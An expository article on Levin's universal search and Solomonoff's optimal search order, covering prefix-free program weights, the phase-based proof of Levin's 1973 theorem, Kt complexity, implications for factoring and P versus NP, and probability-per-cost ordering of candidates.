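# Levin's universal search and the search for good policies among programs

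## Search problems, programs and priors

Levin search, also called universal search, is a method for solving any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives each a share of the computing time that halves with every extra bit of the program's length, and stops when one program's output passes the check. Leonid Levin published the underlying theorem in 1973. On any such problem, the method takes at most about 2^L times as long as the best program for it, where L is that program's length in bits. This factor, called the search constant, does not grow with the size of the problem, but it is usually far too large for the plain method to be practical.

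The method is therefore mostly of theoretical interest. It shows how well a searcher can do if it knows nothing about a problem except how to recognise an answer. It is also relevant to learning agents, because a rule for choosing actions is itself a program, and one can ask how long a search through programs must run before it finds a good one.

### Problems with checkable answers

One search problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. A single multiplication confirms the answer, 83 and 97, but trying the prime numbers in order reaches 83 only at the 23rd attempt. The gap widens quickly with size. For a number of n digits, schoolbook multiplication takes about n² elementary steps, while trial division may need something like 10 to the power of n/2 attempts.

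Graph colouring is a similar problem. A graph is a set of dots, some of them joined by lines, and the task is to give each dot one of three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring means looking at each line once. But 50 dots can be coloured in 3⁵⁰ ways, about 7 × 10²³, and for some graphs only a handful of these work, or none.

Tasks like these are search problems. In a search problem, as Levin defined it in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), one is given a string x and must find a string y of comparable length that satisfies a property A(x, y). Some algorithm must be able to test the property in a time comparable to the length of x. "Comparable" means, roughly, that each quantity is at most a fixed power of the other. In factoring, x is the number and y the list of factors; in colouring, x is the graph and y the colours. The Russian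 original is two pages long and has hardly any proofs. Trakhtenbrot reprinted an English translation, with his own corrections, in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984). Lance Fortnow later had the language model Claude make a smoother translation, as he recounts in *The Levin Translation* (2024) on the blog Computational Complexity.

Every search problem can be solved by testing all the candidates, a method known in Russian as *perebor*. Trakhtenbrot's example is finding true or false values for n variables that make a logical formula true. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try, so each additional variable doubles the work. P versus NP is the question of whether every such problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The question remains open. Most computer scientists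 expect the answer to be no, partly because long efforts to find such algorithms have failed. Past failure is not a safe guide to a particular problem, though. Systems of linear inequalities also seemed to require perebor until Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm for them in 1979. In *Hardness of Search Problems*, a page of his research overview, Levin grants that factoring seems hard for typical numbers, but he adds that nobody has proved anything to support this belief.

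Levin search works without an answer to any of this, and it does not strictly need a fast check either. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* defines a problem as a procedure that takes any candidate and outputs 1 if the candidate is a solution and 0 otherwise. The search time then includes the time spent checking, so a candidate that is slow to verify uses more of it.

### Programs, and why some never stop

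A universal machine is a computer that can carry out any computation, given the right program. The standard mathematical model is the universal Turing machine, which reads a program as a string of zeros and ones from one tape, works on a second, and writes its output on a third. An ordinary computer comes close, but its memory is limited. The length of a program is the number of bits in its string.

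Some programs run forever. This is obvious for a loop that repeats the same instruction, but it can be hard to tell whether other programs halt. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it halts, because nobody has settled Goldbach's conjecture that no such number exists.

No general test can determine whether a program halts. Suppose there were such a test, H. Then we could write a program D that takes any program p as input, uses H to check whether p would halt when run on its own text, and then loops if p would halt and halts if p would loop. If D were run on its own text, it would halt if and only if it did not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

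A search through programs cannot filter out endless loops beforehand. If it ran each program to the end before starting the next, the first endless loop would block it for good, so it has to alternate between programs. A program that halts may still have printed something useless. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, mentions those that "just print 'Hello World'". The search must therefore check each output and continue if the check fails.

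### Weights that sum to at most one

Two algorithms for the same problem can share the time equally. Hutter considers running both at half speed until one finishes, which takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. But there are infinitely many programs, so equal shares would have to be zero. The fractions of time given to the programs must therefore shrink along the list and add up to at most one.

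The usual choice gives a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ. This works only if the programs form a prefix-free code, which is a set of strings none of which is the beginning of another. Here is such a code with four programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Steps out of every 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 400 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 200 |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 100 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 100 |

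The weights sum to exactly 1. If one removes a program, they sum to less. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of a prefix-free code never sum to more than 1. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 0 for tails and 1 for heads. The tosses begin with 110 with probability 1/8, and with any given program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. They cannot begin with two different programs of the code, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that dates from 1986, Solomonoff (2013) uses the same coin tosses to assign probabilities to programs.

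Without the prefix condition, the weights can sum to more than 1. For example, the strings 0, 1, 00 and 01 have weights 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 3/2. If every string counted as a program, the strings of each length would contribute 1, and the sum would diverge.

Hutter describes the machine that enforces the condition. It reads its input tape from left to right without backing up, and the program is defined as the part it has read when it halts. If the machine halts after reading 10, it will halt there whatever follows, so 101 can never be a program. If it loops forever without reading further, no extension of what it has read can be a program either. The tape must carry only zeros and ones, with no marker for the end of the input, so the program's own bits must determine where it ends. According to Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability*, the sum is a probability only because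 the machine has no such marker.

Marking where a program ends takes extra bits. One crude method is to precede the program with a header that gives its length in binary, with every digit doubled, and ends with the pair 01. A program of 1,000 bits then needs a header of only 22 bits, but the header lowers the program's weight by a factor of about four million. More compact codes exist, but the example shows how much the weights depend on the way programs are written. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, the text of a 2021 talk, Levin calls this "the big catch", since every wasted bit doubles the search time.

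The same numbers thus serve both as shares of the search's time and as the prior, the probability that the searcher gives to each program before trying any. One can divide time by these weights without believing that they reflect where solutions lie. The prior also need not depend on program length. Schmidhuber allows any probability distribution on programs, for instance one that takes account of grammar. In many programming languages an opening bracket must follow the word "while", so the bracket has probability 1 and does not lower the program's probability. A long program can therefore have a high prior.

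Program length also measures how complex a piece of data is. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A short program can print "01" 32 times, while a typical result of 64 coin tosses has no program much shorter than the string itself. Switching to another universal machine changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program for one machine runs on another with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on x. In the prior, however, a 100-bit interpreter can change a probability by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, so the constant is negligible only in the limit. No program can compute K(x) for every x, because ruling out a shorter program that prints x requires knowing which shorter programs never halt. Levin's variant Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, is computable.

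When many programs would do the same job, their total weight can matter far more than the length of the shortest. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, compares a string that has one program of 100 bits with a string that has 2⁵⁰ programs of 110 bits each. The longer programs have a combined weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, about a trillion times the weight of the short one.

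### Policies

The programs considered so far print an answer and stop. An agent acting in an environment needs a different kind of program, called a policy, which takes the agent's history (all observations, actions and rewards up to now) and returns the next action.

A simple example is a maze of six squares. The agent starts at the end of a short corridor, facing north, and sees only which of the squares to its left, ahead and right are open. One step ahead is a junction with openings to the left and right. The right-hand square is a dead end, and the left-hand square is a second junction that also opens to the left and right. At this second junction, the left-hand square is a dead end and the right-hand square is the exit. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the exit and 0 otherwise. The quickest way out takes three actions: ahead, left, right.

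The two junctions look the same to the agent, so a policy that uses only the current observation must make the same turn at both and cannot get out in three actions. The policy "take the leftmost opening, and turn round at a dead end" still reaches the exit in six actions, after visiting the second dead end. A policy that uses the history can get out in three actions by turning left at the first junction and right at the next. A policy that ignores its observations and follows the fixed list "ahead, left, right" can do the same, although it would be useless in almost any other maze.

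Finding a policy that leaves this maze within three actions is a search problem, like factoring. The candidates are programs, and checking one means running it in the maze and counting its actions. The check is simple because the maze behaves the same way every time. If a step sometimes took the agent to the wrong square, one successful run would show that the policy can succeed, but not how often.

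### What "near-optimal" can mean

Researchers have made three different claims that Levin search and its relatives are optimal. The claims rest on different assumptions, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Levin's 1973 theorem bounds the running time of universal search against that of the best program for the problem. For any program that solves the problem, Levin search takes at most a constant times as long on every instance, plus a small term for the length of the input. The constant depends on the program but not on the instance. The theorem assumes nothing about where problems come from or which programs are likely to solve them, but it puts no limit on the constant. Schmidhuber remarks that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense in this universe, and on that ground he is ready to class plain Levin search as an academic exercise. Levin is more hopeful. In his 2021 talk he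 asks whether every algorithm for colouring graphs with three colours can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of graphs, or whether there is a "perfect" one that cannot. The question is open. He suspects that the constants need not be enormous, because human brains evolved for jumping about in trees and can still prove theorems, but he offers this only as a feeling.

Another claim concerns expected search time and requires an accurate prior. Suppose that exactly one of two candidates works. Candidate A works with probability 0.6 and takes 10 minutes to run and check, while candidate B works with probability 0.4 and takes 1 minute. The search takes 10.4 minutes on average if it starts with A but only 7 if it starts with B, although B is less likely to work. Solomonoff's rule is to start with the candidate that has the highest probability per unit of time. Running times are usually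 unknown in advance. For that case, he claims that a version of Levin search comes within a factor of 2 of the fastest possible method, provided that the prior contains everything the searcher knows about the problem. He notes that Levin did not assume this and so reached a weaker conclusion. Under this strong assumption, however, most of the difficulty lies in constructing the prior, and Solomonoff warns against reading his result as a solution to artificial intelligence.

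Schmidhuber calls a search bias-optimal if it gives every program at least a share of the total time equal to the program's prior. For example, if a program that solves the problem has prior 1/8 and needs 100 steps, including the time to check its solution, a bias-optimal search must solve the problem by step 800. A near-bias-optimal search may take longer by a small factor. If that factor is 2, it must solve the problem by step 1,600.

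A search can meet one of these guarantees and fail another. Giving candidates A and B fixed shares of 60 and 40 per cent of the time is fair, but the average wait is 11 minutes, longer than if they were tried one after the other in either order. A search that idles for a trillion steps before starting Levin search is far from fair, but it still meets the bound against the best program, because the bound's constant can be large enough to cover the delay. The difference matters most when the prior is wrong. If the searcher expected a solution of about 20 bits and the shortest one has 200, a low expected search time is no longer guaranteed. The other two guarantees still hold, but they ensure only an answer within about 2²⁰⁰ times the running time of that program.

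## 1973 to 1984: Levin's optimal search and its proof

Levin found universal search while studying Andrei Kolmogorov's definition of complexity, which uses a universal machine. In his 2021 talk, Levin recalls noticing that a similar construction gives an algorithm for tiling that is optimal up to a constant factor. The tiling problem is to fill a grid with whole numbers, starting from given numbers along the border, so that neighbouring squares obey certain rules. One can translate any search problem into tiling, so an optimal tiling algorithm gives an optimal algorithm for every search problem.

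Kolmogorov thought this kind of optimality too abstract to help with the question that interested him, how hard particular problems are. He was more interested in the translation into tiling and wanted Levin to publish that instead. Levin held back because he first wanted to show that some popular problem was as general as tiling. He spent years on graph isomorphism (the question whether two graphs differ only in how their dots are labelled) and similar problems, without success. Then he got into trouble with the Soviet authorities, and friends urged him to publish everything he had while he still could. He submitted the paper in June 1972, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search. Levin supposes that his trouble with the authorities led to its publication.

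Most of the paper concerns six problems, including tiling, that are as hard as any search problem can be. Stephen Cook and Richard Karp found such problems independently in North America, and computer scientists now call them NP-complete. The optimal search takes up a single sentence near the end, labelled Theorem 2. There Levin claims that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is the best possible, apart from a constant factor and an extra term comparable to the length of the input. In symbols, let n be the length of the input x, let T(x) be the running time of universal search, and let t(x) be the running time of some program p that solves the problem. Then there are constants c and d, which depend on p but not on x, such that

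T(x) ≤ c · t(x) + (n + 2)^d

for every x that has a solution. The extra term leaves room for the check. By Levin's definition of a search problem, the check may take up to a fixed power of n steps, and universal search has to run it even if p finds its answers faster than anyone can verify them.

The paper contains neither the algorithm nor a proof. Trakhtenbrot thinks the theorem attracted so little attention partly for this reason and partly because the NP-complete problems overshadowed it. He and his colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's algorithm was, so one of them, Sazonov, published his own in 1980. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984) describes the method in one dense paragraph, again without a full proof. When Fortnow had Claude translate the 1973 paper, he also asked it to supply the missing proofs.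 According to his post on Computational Complexity, Claude called these proofs educated guesses that may not match what Levin had in mind.

### The search in phases

The usual version of the algorithm searches in phases, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase k, it goes through all programs of length at most k. It starts each program afresh on the input x and runs it for at most 2^(k−L) steps, where L is the program's length. If the program prints an output, the search uses the remaining steps to check it. If the check passes within the limit, the search prints the output and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next program and, after the last one, to phase k + 1.

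Each new phase therefore doubles the allowance of every program already included and adds programs one bit longer, each with an allowance of one step. The allowances for the code of four programs from the previous section are as follows.

| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
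| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 64 |

Suppose that program 0 runs forever, 10 and 111 print wrong answers, and 110 prints a right answer and passes the check after 5 steps in all. Program 110 gets only 4 steps in phase 5, so it succeeds in phase 6, by which time the search has used at most 124 steps. Program 0 has used about half of them without blocking the search.

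To prove the general bound, we first work out how many steps one phase can take. In phase k, a program of length L gets 2^(k−L) steps, which is 2^k times its weight 2^(−L). By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all programs sum to at most 1. So phase k takes at most 2^k steps, however many programs it includes.

Now take any program of length L that solves the given instance in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first phase in which its allowance reaches t, that is, as soon as 2^(k−L) ≥ t. In the phase before, the allowance was half as large and still less than t. (If t = 1, the program succeeds in phase L, when it first gets a step.) Either way, the allowance in the successful phase is less than 2t, so

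2^k < 2 · 2^L · t.

The phases up to and including this one take at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^k steps. This sum is less than 2 · 2^k, so

total time < 4 · 2^L · t.

If some other program passes the check earlier, the search only stops sooner. The bound therefore holds for every program that solves the instance, and it is tightest for the program with the smallest product 2^L · t. This proves Theorem 2, with 4 · 2^L as the constant factor. If the number of steps in the check is at most a fixed power of n, counting them separately from t gives the extra term in Levin's statement.

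The factor 4 comes from working in phases. If all programs could run side by side, each at a speed proportional to its weight, the program would finish after 2^L · t steps. Restarting the search in each phase multiplies this by up to 2, because the earlier phases together take about as many steps as the last one. Using powers of two as allowances multiplies it by up to 2 again. A program that needs 513 steps fails with an allowance of 512 and then gets 1,024, almost twice what it needs.

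Some texts give the bound as 2^(L+1) · t, which is half as large. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, derives it for essentially the same schedule, using an analysis that he credits to Solomonoff. The bounds differ because Chedid sets t equal to the program's whole allowance in the last phase, so for the program that needs 513 steps, his t would be 1,024. His t already includes the loss from rounding, so only the factor of 2 for the repeated phases remains. If t is instead the time that the program needs, 2^(L+1) · t can be too low by nearly half.

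So far we have counted only the steps of the programs and the checks, but the search must also list the programs, count their steps and switch between them. On a suitable machine this overhead only multiplies the total by a constant. Levin stated Theorem 2 for Kolmogorov–Uspensky machines, whose memory is a graph that the machine rewires as it works. Turing machines keep their data on tapes and can be slower at imitating one another. Li and Vitányi (1990), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, use a classic result that a machine with two work tapes can imitate t steps of a machine with more tapes in about t · log t steps. A search on the two-tape machine could then be slower than programs for the machine with more tapes by a factor that grows very slowly with t.

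The choice of schedule makes a much larger difference. In *On Optimal Inverters*, Chen and Flum first prove a weaker version of the theorem with a simpler schedule, which lists all algorithms and, in round r, runs one more step of each of the first r. An algorithm in place j that needs t steps finishes in round t + j − 1. By then the search has run about (t + j − 1)²/2 steps, so its running time grows with the square of t. This happens because each round adds another algorithm and gives it as many steps as each of the others, so every algorithm's share of the steps keeps shrinking.

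Chen and Flum then restore the constant factor by giving each algorithm half as many steps as the one before it in the list. But the constant is now about 2^j, where j is the algorithm's place in the list. If the list contains all strings in order of length, a 20-bit program is in about the millionth place or later, so the constant is at least about 2^1,000,000 instead of roughly 2^20. This still proves Theorem 2, which puts no limit on the constant. The schedule with weights 2^(−L) proves a stronger result than Levin stated, because it keeps the constant to roughly 2^L for an L-bit program.

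### Length plus the logarithm of time

For example, two programs might solve the same instance, one 20 bits long that needs 1,000 steps and one 25 bits long that needs 10. The 20-bit program gets enough time in phase 30, when its allowance reaches 2^10, or 1,024 steps. The 25-bit program gets enough time in phase 29, when its allowance reaches 2^4, or 16 steps, so the search finds the longer program first. The search stops after at most about 1.1 billion steps, and without the longer program it might have needed twice as many.

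A program succeeds in phase L + log₂ t, rounded up to a whole number. The search therefore orders programs by their length plus the logarithm of their running time, except that two programs that succeed in the same phase may come in either order. An extra bit of length delays success as much as a doubling of the running time. The sum is about 29.97 for the 20-bit program and 28.32 for the 25-bit program.

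The lowest such sum is Kt, which the previous section introduced as a variant of Kolmogorov complexity:

Kt(y | x) = the minimum of L + log₂ t over all programs that print y when given x,

where L is the program's length and t its running time. In his 2021 talk, Levin includes in t the time needed to confirm that y is a solution. The paper of 1984 uses natural logarithms for both terms, so a time of 2^k becomes e^k, but the order is the same. There Levin states that one can solve any search problem as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, by trying the candidates in order of increasing Kt instead of increasing length. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, mentions Levin's name for a number of about 2^Kt, the "age" of a string. It is roughly how long one must wait before universal search produces the string.

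Searching strictly by length fails at the first endless loop, as the previous section explained. Even if every program halted, a slow one could greatly delay a fast one. Suppose a 10-bit program takes 10^15 steps to print a wrong answer and a 12-bit program takes 10 steps to print a right one. Searching by length spends 10^15 steps on the first program before starting the second. Levin search finds the right answer in phase 16, after fewer than 131,072 steps, of which at most 127 went to the slow program. Searching strictly by running time is no better. A machine that reads one bit per step can have up to 2^t programs that finish within t steps, so a short program that needs 1,000 steps might run only after an astronomical number of longer, slightly faster ones.

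Universal search is still a form of perebor, or testing all candidates. Every string y has a program that contains y and prints it, so the search eventually reaches every candidate. Such a program is only a little longer than y, so the search cannot be very much slower than going through the candidates by length. It can be much faster if some program computes y quickly from x. Trakhtenbrot concludes that the theorem rehabilitates perebor. Mathematicians had long suspected that some problems could not be solved without it, and the theorem shows that a search through all strings is optimal if it takes them in the right order.

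Kt is computable because it includes a running-time term. The program that contains y and prints it gives an upper limit m for Kt(y). To find the exact value, it is enough to run every program of length L ≤ m for at most 2^(m−L) steps, which is a finite amount of work. Programs that loop forever can be stopped at their step limit, because a program that exceeds it could not have lowered the value.

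Kt can also measure how hard a single instance is, whereas complexity theory usually measures how the difficulty of a whole family of instances grows with their size. Levin defines the hardness of an instance x as the smallest Kt(y | x) among its solutions y. Running time alone can't measure this, because some program just prints the answer, but Kt also counts the program's length. One can then ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's last theorem, instead of proofs in general. The solution that is easiest to find need not be the shortest, because a short proof may take a very long time to discover. The value depends on the universal machine, but only up to a constant if the machines can simulate each other with at most a constant-factor slowdown.

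For searches that use random bits, it also matters how many programs work. The 1984 paper mentions an electrical analogy by Charles Bennett, in which each successful program is a wire between the same two points. The wire's length is the program's running time, t, and its thickness is the program's probability, 2^(−L). Its resistance is length divided by thickness, or 2^L · t, which is the time needed to find that program alone. Several wires in parallel have a lower resistance than any one of them. In the example above, the 20-bit program has a resistance of about 1,049 million and the 25-bit program about 336 million, but together they have about 254 million. According to Levin, the logarithm of the combined resistance determines how long a random search takes to find a solution, much as Kt does for the search in phases.

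### What the bound depends on

The time t includes the check, so a slow check weakens the guarantee. If a program finds an answer in 1,000 steps but the check takes a million, t is 1,001,000, and a faster program would hardly reduce it. Levin's 1984 paper deals with this by padding the solutions with zeros until the check takes time proportional to the length of the padded solution. Writing down the padded solution also takes at least that long, so the check adds at most a constant factor. Chen and Flum bound the sum of the time to find the answer and the time to verify it, so their theorem also applies to slow checks.

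The running time also depends on where the search carries out the checks. Fortnow first lets universal search list all the strings it produces and then checks each one separately. This multiplies the program's time by the time for one check, because the search may produce a wrong answer at nearly every step and has to check them all. For a program that takes a million steps and a check that takes 10,000, the product is 10 billion. If the check counts toward each program's own time allowance, as in the phases above, the two times are added instead, which gives about 1 million. Without any check, the search would still produce the right answer at some point, but nobody could tell which of its many outputs it was.

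The factor 4 · 2^L is constant only if the same program solves all the instances. For each number there is a program that prints its factors almost at once, but these programs get longer as the numbers grow. For a product of two primes with 300 digits each, the program would have to contain one of the primes, which takes about 1,000 bits, so 4 · 2^L would be more than 2^1000.

On the other hand, the program need not work for every instance. Fermat's method factors a number by looking for a square that exceeds it by another square. For 8051, the example from the previous section, the first square above the number is 90² = 8100, and the difference is 49 = 7², so 8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. The method needs one attempt here, whereas trial division by primes needs 23. It is quick if the two factors are close together and usually very slow if they are not. Universal search takes at most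 a constant factor longer than Fermat's method on the numbers where that method is fast, and at most another constant factor longer than trial division on numbers with a small factor. The user does not have to specify which method suits which number. The programs may even print wrong answers to other instances, since universal search checks each answer and rejects the wrong ones.

Theorem 2 covers only inputs that have a solution. If an instance has none, no output passes the check and the search runs forever. Problems with finitely many candidates have a simple remedy, which Chen and Flum describe in general form. For graph colouring, one can give half the time to universal search and the other half to a program that goes through all possible colourings. The combined algorithm always halts. It takes about twice as long as universal search if a colouring exists, but may take as long as plain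 perebor if none exists. Whether some algorithm is optimal in both cases was an open question, promoted by Juris Hartmanis, when Trakhtenbrot wrote his survey in 1984.

Levin's guarantee also compares the search only with programs that find a solution, and it can be much easier to tell that one exists. Since 2002 there has been a polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime. If the test shows that a number is not prime, the number must have smaller factors, but the test does not find them. Universal search has to find a factor, so it may be far slower than the test. Chen and Flum prove a similar limit for logical formulas. A formula is satisfiable if some values of its variables make it true, and universal search can confirm this by finding such values. They show that this is not the fastest way to recognise satisfiable formulas, even if differences up to a power of the running time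 are ignored, provided that some problem outside P has short, quickly checkable proofs for both its "yes" and its "no" answers. Most researchers believe that such problems exist, though nobody has proved it.

Finally, a comparison up to a constant factor makes sense only if time is measured in the same way for both programs. In his talk, Levin gives examples of false speed-ups. A Turing machine that stores a whole byte in each square of its tape needs fewer steps than one that stores single bits, but each step does more work. A program that skips the final check might also seem faster than universal search by more than a constant factor, because universal search spends time on that check. Levin thinks it is easy to define time in a way that excludes such tricks. He needs a careful definition for his open question about speed-ups by a factor of ten, where even a modest constant matters.

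### Factoring with an unknown running time

Universal search gives a factoring algorithm that can be written in a few lines. For a number N, it goes through the phases and runs each program on N within its allowance. Whenever a program prints a list of numbers, the algorithm tests whether they are all prime and whether their product is N. If so, it prints the list and stops. This check takes polynomial time, since both multiplication and primality testing do.

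These few lines contain no idea about how to factor a number. Yet by the theorem, the algorithm is as fast as any factoring method, up to a constant factor and the time for the check. As Fortnow points out, this includes methods that nobody knows. Suppose that some program of L bits factors every number of n digits in at most n⁵ steps. Then universal search factors such a number in fewer than 4 · 2^L · (n⁵ + v) steps, where v is the time for the check. This bound is polynomial and would hold even if nobody ever discovered the program. Conversely, if universal search takes exponential time to factor numbers, then so does every other factoring method.

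That is why nobody knows how fast the algorithm is. It is easy to write down because it leaves the choice of factoring method to the search, but its running time depends on the best method there is. Proving that it runs in polynomial time would require proving that some polynomial-time factoring program exists, and proving that it does not would require ruling out all such programs. Either result would settle whether factoring can be done in polynomial time, which is still an open question.

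Running the algorithm and timing it would not help much either. Suppose that a slow factoring program has 100 bits and a polynomial-time program has 1,000. The search gives the slow program 2^900 times as much running time because it is 900 bits shorter. The fast program succeeds first only on numbers so large that it runs more than 2^900 times faster than the slow one. On all smaller numbers, an observer would see only the slow program's times, which would suggest that factoring is hard. Fortnow calls the result a theoretical oddity because of constants this large.

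Li and Vitányi describe Leonard Adleman's related view of factoring. Levin's 1984 paper credits Adleman with similar ideas. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but recovering them from the product may take a very long time. Adleman's explanation is that some numbers have a high "potential", the time a computation must spend to find them. He calls a string of n bits k-potent if some program of at most k · log₂ n bits prints it within n^k steps. Its Kt is then at most 2k · log₂ n. There are only about 2 · n^k programs of that size, so a computer can run all of them and list every k-potent string of a given length in polynomial time. The hard-to-find strings are those that are not k-potent for any small k. Adleman proved that factoring is hard if and only if multiplication, again and again, turns numbers that are hard to find in this sense into products that are much easier to find.

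The same reasoning applies to P versus NP. For the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, Chen and Flum prove a theorem, which they credit to Yuri Gurevich, that universal search runs in polynomial time on satisfiable formulas if and only if P = NP. To prove one direction, suppose P = NP. Then some polynomial-time program D decides whether a formula is satisfiable. To find the values, we set the first variable to true and run D on the remaining formula. If it is still satisfiable, we keep the value, and if not, we set the variable to false. We repeat this for each remaining variable. This runs D n times for a formula with n variables, so it still takes polynomial time, and universal search is at most a constant factor slower, apart from the check.

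Conversely, suppose that universal search finishes within p(n) steps on every satisfiable formula of length n, for some polynomial p. Then we can decide every formula in polynomial time by running the search for p(n) steps and answering "no" if it has found nothing. To do this in practice, we would have to know p. If P = NP but nobody knows a suitable polynomial, universal search still finds satisfying values in polynomial time whenever they exist, but on an unsatisfiable formula it keeps running, and we cannot tell when to stop it.

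## From 1984: the order of search that costs least

Levin's theorem holds for every program separately, however likely that program was to work. Ray Solomonoff, who had proposed priors based on program length in the early 1960s, asked in what order a searcher with an opinion about which candidates are likely to work should try them to finish soonest on average. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* lists a 1984 report, *Optimum Sequential Search*, that outlines a proof for Levin's method and includes a simple program to illustrate it. His 1986 paper makes the argument using the example of a gambling house.

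### Probability divided by cost

A gambling house offers a set of bets, all with the same big prize. Bet i costs dᵢ dollars and wins with probability pᵢ. The bets are independent, and a gambler can place each only once. If every bet costs a dollar, the gambler should start with the likeliest. If prices differ, Solomonoff recommends always placing the remaining bet with the largest pᵢ/dᵢ, the highest chance of winning per dollar. He claims that this order minimises the expected amount spent before the first win. The first section illustrated the same rule with two candidate programs in place of bets and minutes in place of dollars.

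Solomonoff states this theorem without a proof, but a short one exists. Take any order and look at two neighbours in it, a and b, with success probabilities p_a and p_b and costs c_a and c_b. Let q be the probability that everything before them fails, so that the search reaches them at all. If a comes first, the search pays c_a, and it also pays c_b if a fails. The expected cost of the pair is then

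q · (c_a + (1 − p_a) · c_b).

If b comes first, the expected cost is

q · (c_b + (1 − p_b) · c_a).

Putting a first lowers the expected cost by q · (p_a · c_b − p_b · c_a). This is positive exactly when p_a/c_a is larger than p_b/c_b, so the candidate with the larger ratio should go first. Swapping the two does not affect the rest of the list, because the search reaches later candidates only if both a and b fail. Any finite list that is not in decreasing order of the ratio has two neighbours in the wrong order. Each swap of such a pair lowers the expected cost, and repeated swaps sort the list, so the sorted list has the lowest expected cost.

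The proof hardly changes if exactly one candidate works, as when someone looks for a lost object. Let r be the probability that the object is not in any of the places searched before a and b. If a comes first, the pair adds r · c_a + (r − p_a) · c_b to the expected total, and comparing this with the amount when b comes first gives the same rule.

In this form the rule is older than Solomonoff's paper. Ross's *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* credits it to Blackwell, and Black's *Discrete Sequential Search* (1965) gives a geometric proof. An object lies in one of several regions, and searching the right region may still miss it. Black plots the probability of having found the object against the money spent. Each search adds a triangle, as wide as its cost and as tall as its chance of finding the object. The expected cost is the area of these triangles plus the area above them. Every policy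 with a finite expected cost arranges the same triangles in a different order, so the cheapest policy puts the steepest ones first.

When a look can miss the object, the best schedule of repeated looks can be irregular. Suppose that the object is in region A with probability 0.6 and in region B with probability 0.4. Each look costs a dollar, and a look at the right region misses the object half the time in A and a tenth of the time in B. Successive looks at A find the object with probability 0.3, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.0375, and those at B with probability 0.36 and 0.036. The best policy starts with B, although the object is more likely to be in A, then looks at A four times before returning to B. The same calculation applies to programs that use random bits and may need several runs to succeed.

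The rule can fail if candidates tend to succeed together. Suppose A and B both work with probability 0.5, but always in the same cases, while C works with probability 0.4 in other cases. Each takes a minute. The order A, B, C takes 2 minutes on average, because B always fails when A does. The order A, C, B takes 1.6 minutes. In his working notes *LevinSearch79*, Solomonoff (1979) already tries algorithms in order of probability divided by cost, but he warns that this may not be the best strategy in general. He also considers using the results of early trials to adjust the probabilities of later ones. In the 1986 paper, he claims that Levin's method is within a factor of 4 of the best when the searcher may learn in this way, and within a factor of 2 when the probabilities stay fixed.

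### Unknown running times

Sorting programs by probability divided by running time requires knowing their running times. In general, the only way to learn a program's running time is to run it, which is the work that sorting was meant to avoid. Programs that never halt have a ratio of 0 and belong last, but no test can identify all of them.

Levin's search sorts programs while running them. As the previous section showed, programs finish in order of length plus the logarithm of running time, except within a phase. This is the ideal order, that of increasing t/p, where p is a program's prior and t is the number of steps it needs. Programs that first finish in the same phase may be out of order, but their values of t/p differ by less than a factor of 2.

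The order is therefore nearly ideal, but the search can still take far longer than it would if the running times were known. Suppose there are only two programs, an endless one of 1 bit and a right one of 20 bits that takes 1,000 steps. A searcher who knew the running times would skip the endless program and finish after 1,000 steps. Levin search completes the right program in phase 30, and by then it has run the endless one for about a billion steps, so the search takes about a million times longer. Solomonoff's factor of 2 is a comparison only with searchers who also have to learn running times by experiment.

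Black's argument shows why fixed shares of time suit a searcher who knows nothing about running times. Suppose that exactly one program is right, that the wrong ones run forever, and that the right program's running time is equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as 1,000 to 2,000 steps or 1 million to 2 million, up to some distant limit. After a program with prior p has run for s steps, the chance that it is right and finishes at the next step is proportional to p/s. Each further step on the same program is thus slightly less likely to succeed than the one before, and the searcher should always run the program with the largest p/s. Once a program has had more than its share of time, its p/s drops below the others', and they run until they catch up. The running times therefore stay in proportion to the priors, as in Levin search with all programs side by side. Running the programs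 in phases instead can take up to 4 times as long, as derived in the previous section.

A searcher with better information should not use fixed shares. For example, if it knew that the right program takes exactly a million steps, it should finish one program before starting the next, because each step on a program brings it closer to the end and makes it more worthwhile to continue.

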